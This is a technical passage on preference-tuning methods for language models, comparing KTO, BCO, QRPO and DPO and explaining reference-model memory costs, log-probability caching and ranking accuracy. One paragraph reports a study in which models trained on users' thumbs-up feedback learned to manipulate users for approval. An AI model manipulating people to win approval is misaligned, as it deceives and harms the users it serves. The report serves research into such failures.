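A training step raises the log-probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. The size of each push is β times the weight times the update factor, σ(1 − σ). This factor peaks at 0.25 when Δ equals z₀ and shrinks as Δ moves away from z₀ in either direction. DPO, by contrast, pushes harder the more badly the policy misranks a pair.

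Suppose the policy drifts and z₀ rises to 4, while Δ stays the same for both responses. The desirable response's loss rises from 0.475 to 0.550. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this stops the policy from raising probabilities bluntly, since the baseline rises too. But KTO sends no gradient through z₀, so the baseline can change only the update factor. In this example, the factor falls from 0.249 to 0.248 for the desirable response and from 0.229 to 0.206 for the undesirable one. The baseline still seems to matter in practice. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 4.0 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 3.6 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

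Real feedback is rarely balanced. With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable responses, equal weights would let the undesirable ones dominate. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Here that means λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They found the range by experiment, and suggest going below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than writing excellent ones.

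KTO also needs a higher learning rate, usually 2 to 10 times the best one for DPO. For models of about 8 billion parameters, the KTO paper recommends 5 × 10⁻⁶, against a DPO default of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Anyone who switches from DPO to KTO without raising the learning rate may therefore undertrain the model.

### BCO: a classifier with one threshold

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats predicting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an ordinary classification problem. The implicit reward r̂ = βΔ, minus a threshold δ, is the log-odds of a thumbs-up. The loss is −log σ(r̂ − δ) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(δ − r̂) for a thumbs-down.

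They connect this loss to DPO with a short proof. For any numbers a and b,

(1 + e^−a)(1 + e^−b) = 1 + e^−(a+b) + e^−a + e^−b

which is larger than 1 + e^−(a+b). Taking logarithms, with a = r̂_c − δ and b = δ − r̂_r, shows that the two classification losses for a pair always add up to more than its DPO loss. Lowering the first therefore lowers a ceiling on the second. The ceiling is lowest when δ lies halfway between the two implicit rewards. BCO estimates δ as the midpoint between the average implicit reward of thumbs-up responses and that of thumbs-down responses, smoothed over training steps.

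The upper bound is not very tight. For the implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.5 in the example, the DPO loss is 0.403, while the two classification losses add up to 1.072 with δ = 0 and 1.067 with the best threshold, −0.15. If both log-probabilities then fall by 4, the sum rises to 1.139 with δ = 0 but stays at 1.067 with an updated threshold. With a moving threshold, BCO's loss, like DPO's, therefore does not change when all responses' log-probabilities fall by the same amount. The proof also assumes pairs. For clicks on unrelated prompts, there is no DPO loss to bound, and a single δ cannot cancel a term that varies from prompt to prompt.

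KTO and BCO differ most on responses that are very hard for the policy to fit. If a liked response has β(Δ − z₀) = −5, KTO's update factor is 0.007, while BCO's is 0.993. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's small update an advantage because such a label may be wrong, though they acknowledge that KTO may also ignore difficult examples that the model needs. Jung and colleagues consider the small update a flaw. The experiments are inconclusive. In the KTO paper, replacing KTO's loss with the logarithmic kind that BCO uses lowered the GSM8K score by 11.0 points, but BCO generally did better than KTO when Jung and colleagues compared answers in chat.

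### QRPO: making the prompt-only term known

Some developers have a numerical score for each response, from a reward model or a set of software tests. DPO uses only which of two scores is higher. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) fit the policy to the scores directly. The target for each response is the optimal policy's implicit reward, r(x, y) − β log Z(x), and training is a regression that minimizes the squared difference between this target and the implicit reward of the policy being trained. This method can train on a single response, but it requires a value for Z(x).

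Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. Estimating it by sampling is possible in principle but impractical, because rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples.

QRPO avoids the estimate by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Whatever the original rewards looked like, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that ties are rare. The average then has an exact value:

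Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β( e^(1/β) − 1 )

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,202 and β log Z is 0.770 for every prompt. A response at quantile 0.9 has a target of 0.9 − 0.770 = 0.130. Dividing by β gives a target log-ratio of 1.30, so the response should become 3.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The best response should become 10 times as likely, while a response at the median should fall to 7% of its original probability. Any response below quantile 0.77 should become less likely, even if it is better than most of the reference model's responses.

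These fixed targets leave less room for lowering the probability of both responses in a pair, which DPO can do. Two excellent responses can both gain probability, whereas DPO has to raise one relative to the other.

QRPO cannot learn from clicks alone, though, because computing a quantile requires a reward function that can score new samples from the reference model. The researchers used between 1 and 20 samples per prompt. With only one, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, so the method is again comparing two responses to the same prompt, one of them generated by the reference model. A pass-or-fail test also breaks the even spread of quantiles, and the paper derives a separate formula for rewards with few possible values.

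| Method | Data for one example | What replaces the partner | What the label has to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Prompt, response, good or bad label | KL baseline estimated from the batch | Better or worse than the policy's average response |
| BCO | Prompt, response, good or bad label | Midpoint of average implicit rewards | Above or below one threshold for all prompts |
| QRPO | Prompt, response, score, and scores for reference samples | Exact value of Z | Rank among the reference model's responses |

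*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) shows when single labels could carry the same information as comparisons. It rewrites the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, as two terms. One contains no preference labels, and the other multiplies each response's log-probability by the probability that the response beats a random alternative, minus one half. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can stand in for that probability if a response that beats 80% of the alternatives gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time. But users have no reason to click that way, because they see one answer and judge it by what they hoped for. They may approve of mediocre answers to easy questions and complain about good answers to hard ones.

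### Tests that split existing pairs

Most of the evidence on KTO comes from preference datasets that researchers split into single responses, labeling each chosen response desirable and each rejected one undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with three public datasets and seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. This was partly because the DPO models rambled and made up entire conversations.

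They also tried to remove the pairing from the data. In one test they kept a single response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which left 28% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on it with KTO won 63.1% of comparisons against the fine-tuning targets, while DPO on the full pairs won 60.0%. The 90% confidence intervals, about 3.7 points either way, overlap. In another test they discarded 90% of the desirable responses and set λ_D to 13.33, and KTO still matched or beat DPO with Llama 7B. These tests show that KTO does not need both responses during training. But the labels still came from comparisons, in which a response counted as desirable if it beat another answer to the same prompt.

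Researchers who later proposed rival methods found less favorable results for KTO. In the table, the figures in brackets are for KTO with one response per prompt.

| Researchers | Model and data | Measure | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Zephyr-β-SFT, UltraFeedback | GSM8K | 40.0 | 53.5 (50.0) |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Mistral 7B, OpenAssistant | Win rate, % | 60.0 | 65.2 (63.1) |
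| Guo and colleagues | Mistral-7B-sft, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, % | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Guo and colleagues | Mistral-7B-sft, UltraFeedback | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.52 | 5.98 |
| Guo and colleagues | Mistral-7B-sft, UltraFeedback | IFEval | 19.2 | 25.7 |

AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench both use a language model to judge chat answers, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. Guo and colleagues tried five values of β for each method and got mixed results, with DPO also ahead on two knowledge tests, ARC and TruthfulQA. They also found a limit to KTO's tolerance of unbalanced labels. When they discarded 99% of the desirable responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, KTO's win rate was 22.56% and the model produced repetitive, meaningless text. Discarding 99% of the undesirable responses instead left a win rate of 48.33%, so desirable responses are evidently more important to collect.

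Jung and colleagues split the pairs in UltraFeedback and a second dataset, Capybara, and trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning but usually trailed DPO, while BCO roughly equaled DPO. KTO's baseline collapsed to zero early in training, which they attributed to the rule that keeps it from going negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted such a collapse for models already fine-tuned on the desirable responses, as these had been. The comparison also used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for every method, a tenth of what KTO's developers advise. I would therefore not rely much on the size of KTO's deficit, though the original KTO experiments mostly used DPO's learning rate too.

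The newest comparison of KTO and DPO is in *Bathys* (2026), a report on training agents for long web searches. Both methods used the same pool of preference data, with agent transcripts of up to 128,000 tokens. KTO produced the better and more stable model, which the developers used as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They note that they compared whole training recipes, since KTO trained on single transcripts and DPO on pairs.

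### Scores, ratings and clicks

QRPO's advantage over DPO was measured on data with a score for every response. Matrenok and colleagues gave each method 225 training runs and used the same reward model to label all the data. Starting from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter supervised model, QRPO scored 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 against DPO's 47.7% when trained on the Magpie-Air dataset, and 49.8% against 39.4% when trained on UltraFeedback. With Mistral 7B, the gain was smaller on Magpie-Air (44.4% against 42.1%), and both methods scored 38.8% on UltraFeedback. On programming problems, where the score was the share of tests passed, QRPO improved on the starting model's 20.9% to reach 32.7%, while DPO reached 30.2%.

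Models trained with QRPO were also less prone to favoring long answers, as were models trained with REBEL, which uses pairs but fits the size of the score difference. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the scores rather than from giving up pairs. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that their developers aligned with QRPO. For the next version, Xu and colleagues went back to DPO. They used only its online form for the 8-billion-parameter model, with 12 new responses sampled per prompt.

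Human ratings are closer to the kind of data KTO and BCO were designed for. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated the helpfulness of individual responses, two per prompt. Most of the prompts came from real ChatGPT users. Jung and colleagues turned the highest rating into a thumbs-up and every other rating into a thumbs-down. For DPO, they paired the two responses to each prompt and dropped ties, which left 7,221 pairs. About 39% of the responses had a thumbs-up, so in roughly 23% of the pairs both responses had a thumbs-down, though DPO was still trained to prefer the higher-rated one.

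BCO nevertheless won more comparisons than DPO on all four base models, while KTO did so only on the small ones. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 28.6% after BCO, 26.0% after DPO and 23.4% after KTO. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, DPO was slightly ahead of BCO, 31.0% to 30.5%, with KTO at 28.3%. The weighting may have handicapped KTO. The paper gives λ_U, the weight on undesirable examples, as 1.58 to correct the imbalance, but thumbs-down labels were already the majority. If the researchers used that value, the weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable examples was 0.4, far below the recommended minimum of 1.

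Jung and colleagues name the lack of benchmarks with real binary feedback as the main limitation of their work. *ToolRec* (2026) and *InitGen* (2026) both train on such feedback, applying weighted versions of KTO to production logs from assistants that suggest queries to users. Clicks bring problems that data made by splitting preference pairs does not have, because users can react only to the suggestions the system displays, and very active users supply a disproportionate share of the reactions. *InitGen* gives those users less weight and excludes sets of suggestions that nobody saw. *ToolRec* uses the larger of two confidence weights for a positive example and the smaller for a negative one, so an ignored suggestion counts heavily only if both weights are high. Its developers tested each model on live traffic from 5% of users. Logs like these contain no pairs, so they cannot show whether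 DPO would have done better.

Negative labels are sometimes entirely inferred. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues) adapts a model to one person by treating that person's data as positive and everyone else's as negative. Much of what other people like also suits this user, so the method has to correct for negatives that are not really bad.

A thumbs-up means only that the user was pleased, so even accurate labels can teach a model the wrong behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users learned to manipulate users for approval. The researchers attribute the manipulation to the imperfect feedback and expect other training methods to produce it as well.

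## Fitting the reference model into GPU memory

DPO, KTO, BCO and QRPO all need a reference model. The simplest implementation keeps it in GPU memory alongside the policy. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the reference model adds 16 GB to the 128 GB that full training of the policy takes. DPO needs the reference model only to compute two numbers per preference pair, so developers who train on a fixed dataset can compute those numbers in advance and then remove the model from memory.

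### Counting the bytes

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual count for mixed-precision training, which does most arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for its weight and 2 bytes for its gradient. The Adam optimizer, of which AdamW is a variant, adds three 32-bit numbers of 4 bytes each: a more precise copy of the weight, a running average of the gradient and a running average of the gradient's square. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, a figure that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses.

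The frozen reference model needs neither gradients nor optimizer state, so in bf16, a common 16-bit format, it takes only 2 bytes per parameter. PPO needs four models: the policy, the reference model, a frozen reward model and a trained critic, which estimates how much reward an unfinished response will earn. The count below assumes that all four are the same size.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
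|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | None | 16 | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 18 | 144 GB | 1,260 GB |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward | 36 | 288 GB | 2,520 GB |

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) assumes 18 bytes of memory per trained parameter, which is consistent with storing gradients in 32-bit precision. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it estimates that DPO needs about 140 GB, half of the roughly 280 GB needed for PPO.

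Hugging Face's training library, TRL, loads a model in 32-bit precision by default when the user gives only its name. At that precision, a reference model takes 4 bytes per parameter, or 32 GB for 8 billion parameters, so it is worth loading it separately in bf16.

DPO's memory advantage over PPO is largest when all parameters are trained. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) reports no experiments with full PPO training because of its "extreme cost". It instead uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, together called an adapter. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes keeping only one base model in memory and representing PPO's other three models as adapters and output layers on top of it.

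Reinforcement learning now needs less memory too. GRPO, which is common in training reasoning models, has no critic, and the survey lists the same parameter memory for it as for DPO. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) names lower memory pressure as one of the main reasons for GRPO's popularity. The remaining difference is the compute needed to generate responses during training, which DPO avoids. When the Tülu 3 developers compared PPO with DPO, average scores were similar, but PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one.

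### How sharding changes the reference model's share

Full training of an 8-billion-parameter model does not fit on a single 80 GB GPU, with or without a reference model. Developers therefore shard the training state, so that each GPU stores only a part. In ZeRO, introduced by Rajbhandari and colleagues, the first stage shards the optimizer state, the second also shards the gradients, and the third also shards the weights. A reference model consists only of weights, so only the third stage reduces the memory it takes on each GPU.

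| What 8 GPUs shard | Policy, per GPU | Reference, per GPU | Reference's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 128 GB | 16 GB | 11% |
| Optimizer state | 44 GB | 16 GB | 27% |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 30 GB | 16 GB | 35% |
| Everything, including the reference | 16 GB | 2 GB | 11% |

If the policy is fully sharded but every GPU holds a full copy of the reference model, each model takes up 16 GB per GPU. Sharding weights increases communication between GPUs, because they must send each other the weights whenever a layer needs them. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the increase at 50%.

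A reference model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, so there is little choice but to shard it across 80 GB GPUs. The policy's 1,120 GB would already fill 14 of these GPUs, and the reference model adds only two more, not counting memory for anything else.

### Memory for the responses

Besides the models counted so far, training also stores activations, the intermediate results from which the backward pass computes gradients. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a model with 1.5 billion parameters take 24 GB, and a batch of 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens adds about 60 GB of activations. Activation checkpointing, also called gradient checkpointing, stores only some activations and recomputes the rest when needed. This lowers the 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by 33%. TRL enables it by default.

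Training on pairs doubles the number of sequences. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns that the spare memory measured in pretraining therefore doesn't predict how much will be spare in DPO. It also notes that most implementations process the shared prompt twice. With a 1,500-token prompt and two 250-token responses, the model processes 3,500 tokens per pair, although only 2,000 are distinct.

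The model's final output is especially large because it contains one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. At TRL's default settings, a GPU processes 8 pairs at a time, with up to 1,024 tokens per sequence. For a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, the logits take up to about 5 GB in 16-bit precision. The reference model's logits take the same amount. In the sample code in Hugging Face's *Training customization*, the policy's logits stay in memory while the reference model computes its own.

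### The measured cost of the reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, measured how much memory and time a reference model adds to training when it is kept on the GPUs. SimPO needs no reference model because it replaces DPO's implicit reward with the policy's average log-probability per token. The comparison used Llama 3 8B on eight 80 GB H100 GPUs. Peak memory per GPU was 77 GB with DPO and 69 GB with SimPO, about 10% less. SimPO also took roughly 20% less time.

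The difference in time matches a simple count of computation. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass takes 1 unit, the policy's step with activation checkpointing uses 1 unit for the forward pass, 1 for recomputing activations and 2 for the backward pass. The reference model adds one forward pass, so removing it saves 1 unit out of 5, or 20%. Without activation checkpointing, removing it would save 1 out of 4, or 25%.

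The measured 10% difference in memory matches the reference model's 11% share of the byte count partly by coincidence. The policy's 128 GB could not have fitted on one GPU, so the run must have sharded or offloaded some of it. Nous Research's *Simpo Training*, a third-party guide, launches SimPO with the third stage of ZeRO. If Meng and colleagues did the same for both models, the policy's weights, gradients and optimizer state took 16 GB of the 69 GB, and a sharded reference model would have added only 2 GB, whereas the measured difference was 8 GB.

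The reference model's forward pass may explain much of the other 6 GB. In the guide's setup, each GPU processes two pairs at a time. With sequences of 2,048 tokens and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, the reference model's logits take 2.1 GB in 16-bit precision and 4.2 GB in 32-bit. The saving in gigabytes therefore depends on batch size, sequence length, vocabulary size and sharding, and the 10% figure does not apply to other configurations.

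Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if the reference model's forward passes ran separately from training, but add that this was not standard practice. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) still lists memory inefficiency among DPO's main limitations. That criticism applies to an implementation that keeps both models loaded, so it is a weak reason to abandon DPO when the dataset is fixed.

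### Caching the reference log-probabilities

The two reference log-probabilities in the DPO loss stay the same throughout training, so they can be computed once and cached. One loads the starting model, runs it over the dataset without computing gradients, and stores the two sums of token log-probabilities for each pair. Training then loads only the policy and reads the stored numbers. At 4 bytes per number, 300,000 pairs take 2.4 MB, compared with 140 GB for keeping a reference model of that size in memory.

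Tülu 3 found caching the reference model's log probabilities useful for its 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained with DPO for 19 hours on 64 H100s. It also ran the chosen and rejected responses through the model separately instead of as one large batch. In tests on a Llama 3.1 model, the two changes reduced peak memory and left the training loss nearly identical. In TRL, the setting `precompute_ref_log_probs` turns caching on and is off by default.

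Caching saves time only if the stored values are used more than once. In the units above, one pass over the data takes 5 per batch with or without caching, because caching only moves the reference model's work to the beginning. With TRL's default of three passes, training takes 15 if the reference model stays in memory and 1 + 3 · 4 = 13 with caching. The stored values don't depend on β or the learning rate, so later runs can change these settings and reuse the values if they start from the same model. The preparatory pass can also use larger batches than training because it stores nothing for a backward pass.

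Precomputing helps more as the number of reference models grows. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes DPO with several reference models. Running them all at every step would have exceeded the project's budget, so the researchers computed all reference values beforehand. Five reference models would require storing ten numbers per pair, or 12 MB for 300,000 pairs.

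Variants of the loss that weight tokens differently or use a random selection of them need one cached number per token instead of a single sum per response. At 500 tokens per response, 300,000 pairs take 1.2 GB, which fits easily on a disk.

Cached reference log-probabilities are valid only for the exact text and model that produced them. Changing the maximum length, the chat formatting or the starting model makes them wrong, and training may continue without an error message. The first loss is a simple check because it should be 0.693 when the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, though rounding can cause small deviations. A clearly different loss, or average margins far from zero at the first step, means that the cached log-probabilities don't match the policy's. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, would also cause a mismatch, but TRL disables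 it by default in both models.

### When caching fails

Caching the reference log probabilities requires the reference model to stay the same for the whole run. Some training methods periodically replace it with a newer version of the policy, which makes the cached values obsolete. TRL therefore does not allow `precompute_ref_log_probs` to be used with `sync_ref_model`, the setting that performs these updates.

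The reference model's log-probabilities cannot be cached before training if the responses are sampled during training, as in the online version of DPO that Xu and colleagues used for Apertus 1.5. Caching can still work one round at a time if a developer samples a large batch of responses, has them judged and then trains on all of them. But if sampling and training alternate at every step, the reference model has to remain available.

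TRL does not support caching for streamed datasets, whether for training or evaluation. These datasets deliver examples during training instead of loading a complete table first. A developer with finite data can avoid the restriction by saving the data as an ordinary dataset.

TRL also does not allow caching together with Liger Kernel, a set of optimized GPU routines. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* says Liger can reduce memory use by 60%, though this is a general figure, not one measured on DPO. Liger could save more memory than caching when the reference model is sharded and the activations are large. The only reliable way to choose between them is to measure peak memory with each.

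### Recovering the reference model from an adapter

A separate reference model accounts for a larger share of memory with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the frozen base weights take 16 GB in bf16. An adapter with 80 million parameters adds about 1.3 GB, including gradients and optimizer state. A separate reference model would add another 16 GB, almost doubling the total.

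When DPO trains only an adapter on a frozen base model, it does not need a separate copy of the reference model. Switching the adapter off gives the base model's log-probabilities, which serve as the reference, and switching it on gives the policy's. This uses no extra memory for weights, though the reference forward pass still takes time. Unlike caching the reference log-probabilities in advance, it also works with streamed and newly sampled data.

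However, the base model must be the intended reference model. If a developer also used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning and then continues training the same adapter with DPO, switching the adapter off gives the model from before supervised fine-tuning. The policy would then start with nonzero margins, and DPO would measure changes against a model that may not follow instructions.

An older version of Hugging Face's documentation describes three ways to handle this case:

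- Load two complete models, each with the fine-tuned adapter. This works but wastes memory.
- Merge the fine-tuned adapter into the base model and train a new adapter on top. Switching off the new adapter then gives the right reference model.
- Load the fine-tuned adapter twice under different names, train one copy and keep the other as the reference. The extra memory is only about the size of the adapter.

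Merging is harder with QLoRA because the adapter trains on a base model stored in 4-bit precision and learns to work with the rounded weights. According to the same documentation, merging the adapter into the original weights lowers performance by 1–2% and leads to more empty responses. The recommended procedure is to round the base model first, merge the adapter and convert the result back to 16 bits. Running DPO with QLoRA then requires rounding the merged model again, unless the adapter is loaded twice instead of merged.

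The current trainer no longer lists the settings for naming the two adapters. If the user does not supply a reference model, it uses the policy's state before DPO. A first-step loss near 0.693 shows that the trainer has recovered the right starting point.

### Quantizing or offloading the reference model

When the reference model has to stay in memory, quantization can shrink it by storing its weights with fewer bits. Besta and colleagues describe this as common, since the reference model only runs forward passes. An 8-bit version of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 GB instead of 16 GB. TRL accepts 8-bit reference models.

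Quantizing the reference model changes its log-probabilities, and small errors add up over a long response. Suppose rounding lowers the log-probability by an average of 0.01 per token. The total error is then 5 for a chosen response of 500 tokens and 3 for a rejected response of 300 tokens. With β = 0.1, the pair starts with a margin of 0.2 instead of zero, and the predicted preference is 55% instead of 50%. Training would then put slightly less weight on pairs where the longer response won and slightly more on those where it lost. The errors would cancel if both responses had the same length. Comparing the quantized and 16-bit log-probabilities on a few hundred pairs shows whether the problem is large enough to matter. The problem does not arise with QLoRA if the policy and the reference model share the same quantized base.

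Offloading keeps the reference weights in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU when needed. Unlike quantization, it leaves the loss unchanged. Rajbhandari and colleagues mention that transfers can take up to half the training time in systems that offload the model being trained. Offloading a frozen model is easier because its weights never have to be copied back. At 25 GB per second, copying 16 GB takes 0.64 seconds and copying 140 GB takes 5.6 seconds. If one optimizer step combines several small batches, the reference model can score them all after a single transfer.

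### Reducing the memory that pairs take

Removing the reference model does not always free enough memory, and it is not always the most effective change. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) measured several alternatives while training an adapter for Qwen3 4B on eight accelerators with 32 GiB of memory each.

In their first comparison, combining chosen and rejected responses in one batch made each step 4.9% faster but raised peak memory from 18.6 to 23.6 GB, so running them separately makes sense when memory is short. Hugging Face's trainer combined them because a single forward pass is faster when the model is sharded, according to its older documentation. Separate passes do not halve memory, because the weights stay the same size and computing the loss requires both responses before the backward pass can begin.

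Computing fewer logits saved even more memory. The loss uses only the response tokens, but a standard implementation also computes logits for the prompt and for the padding that makes sequences equal in length. Skipping these positions lowered peak memory from 23.6 to 14.7 GB without changing the implicit rewards. That saving of 8.9 GB is more than the 8 GB that a separate bf16 reference model of this size would take. Scoring only 60% of the response tokens saved just another 0.6 GB, which is little reason to discard training signal.

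Wu and colleagues also tried to save computation by running the backward pass for only one response in each pair, either the chosen or the rejected one, picked at random. They doubled the result, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. Training took 30–33% less time across two runs with Qwen and one with Mistral 7B, while average benchmark accuracy fell by 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points. Peak memory was only about 7% lower than with separate passes, so the method is mainly useful when time is the constraint.

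Shorter sequences also save memory, but truncation can remove the responses that the model needs to compare. TRL's default limit of 1,024 tokens covers the prompt and response together, and the trainer cuts any excess from the end. If the prompt alone fills the limit, both responses are lost and the pair provides no training signal. Filtering out such examples is safer than truncating them. TRL can also save memory by processing batches without padding or by moving activations to main memory, though the latter slows training somewhat.

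### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends mainly on how the policy is trained and whether the data is known in advance.

1. Measure the policy without a reference model, using the longest pairs in the dataset. Leave some room, because scattered gaps between stored blocks can make memory run out early. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw failures with over 30% of memory still free. If the policy alone does not fit, shard it over more GPUs, train an adapter or reduce the memory that the responses take.
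2. When training an adapter, obtain the reference model by switching it off. If supervised fine-tuning also produced an adapter, merge that one first or keep a frozen copy of it.
3. For full training on a fixed dataset with a fixed reference model, cache the log-probabilities. Check that the first loss is close to 0.693, and create a new cache whenever the text or starting model changes.
4. If responses arrive in rounds, cache them after each round. If they arrive continuously, or the reference model changes during training, keep it in bf16 and shard it along with the policy. Offload it if it still does not fit. Quantize it only after checking the effect on the log-probabilities.
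5. If memory is still short, run the two responses separately and avoid computing logits for the prompt. In TRL, compare caching with Liger on the longest pairs, since the two cannot run together.

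## Changing or removing the reference model

Once its log-probabilities are cached, the reference model adds little memory or compute to training, so the stronger reason to change or drop it is its effect on learning. It keeps the policy close to its starting point, but it also means that DPO rewards a change in how the policy ranks two responses rather than the ranking itself. SimPO and ORPO don't use a reference model. Other methods choose a stronger one, update it during training, or ignore it for some pairs.

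### A low loss with the wrong ranking

Let d_θ be the policy's lead for the chosen response, log π_θ(y_c|x) − log π_θ(y_r|x), and let d_ref be the reference model's lead. A negative lead means that the model gives the rejected response the higher probability. Rearranging the DPO loss gives

L = −E[ log σ( β( d_θ − d_ref ) ) ]

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 in log probability, so d_ref = −20. Training moves the policy's lead by 15, to −5. The loss falls from 0.693 to −log σ(1.5) = 0.20, but the policy still gives the rejected response about 148 times the probability of the chosen one. The factor that scales the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18, so this pair now has much less influence on training.

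Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the policy ranks a pair correctly only when the loss is at most −log σ(−β·d_ref), which is 0.127 in this example. If the reference model favored the rejected response by 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. The cached reference log-probabilities are enough to calculate this threshold for every pair before training. The pairs Chen and colleagues identified as hard to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

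They also trained models of three sizes on Anthropic's dialogue data. With Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. A range of public models trained with DPO or RLHF ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. Meng and colleagues looked at training pairs in which a DPO model's implicit reward was higher for the chosen response. In almost half of them, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability per token.

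Part of the gap is what the KL penalty asks for. If a share p of annotators prefers the chosen response, the optimal policy's lead is

d_opt = d_ref + (1/β) · log[ p/(1 − p) ]

With p = 0.8, the example gives −20 + 13.9 = −6.1, so the rejected response would stay ahead even after perfect training. Only a majority of more than 88% would reverse the order. But this explains only a little of what Chen and colleagues observed. They calculated that a perfectly optimized model would rank between 90% and 100% of the pairs in one dataset correctly by total log-probability, depending on β. The DPO-trained model Zephyr 7B ranked 42% correctly.

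Even a good model can rank many pairs wrongly, because total log-probability falls with every extra token and annotators often prefer the longer response. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but once the weights had moved far from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

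In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found the same tension when they varied β. They trained a supervised Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and measured its score on AlpacaEval 2.

| β | AlpacaEval 2, % | Pairs the policy ranks correctly, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4 |
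| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4 |

Lowering β, which loosens the tie to the reference model, improved the ranking at every step, but the answers got worse below β = 0.01. A second model, Tulu 2 7B, did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. At low β, a few tokens changed probability by enormous factors. The end-of-response token lost the most, which made the outputs longer. A developer who finds that DPO changes the model too little at the usual β of 0.1 should therefore try lower values, reading the outputs at each one, before removing the reference model.

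### What takes the reference model's place

Deleting the reference terms from DPO leaves −log σ(β·d_θ). Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to maximizing reward plus a bonus for entropy (randomness). This is equivalent to using a reference model that assigns every response the same probability. With the best β for each loss, the version without a reference model scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.25 for DPO. It ranked more pairs correctly (70% against 61%), but its answers were twice as long as DPO's.

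The reference model evidently helps correct for response length. A long response has a low log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, and the ratio between them cancels much of this effect. Without the ratio, training the policy to score a long chosen response above a short rejected one has to raise the probability of long text in general.

SimPO handles length by averaging over tokens. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, its loss is

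L = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log π_θ(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) · log π_θ(y_r|x) − γ ) ]

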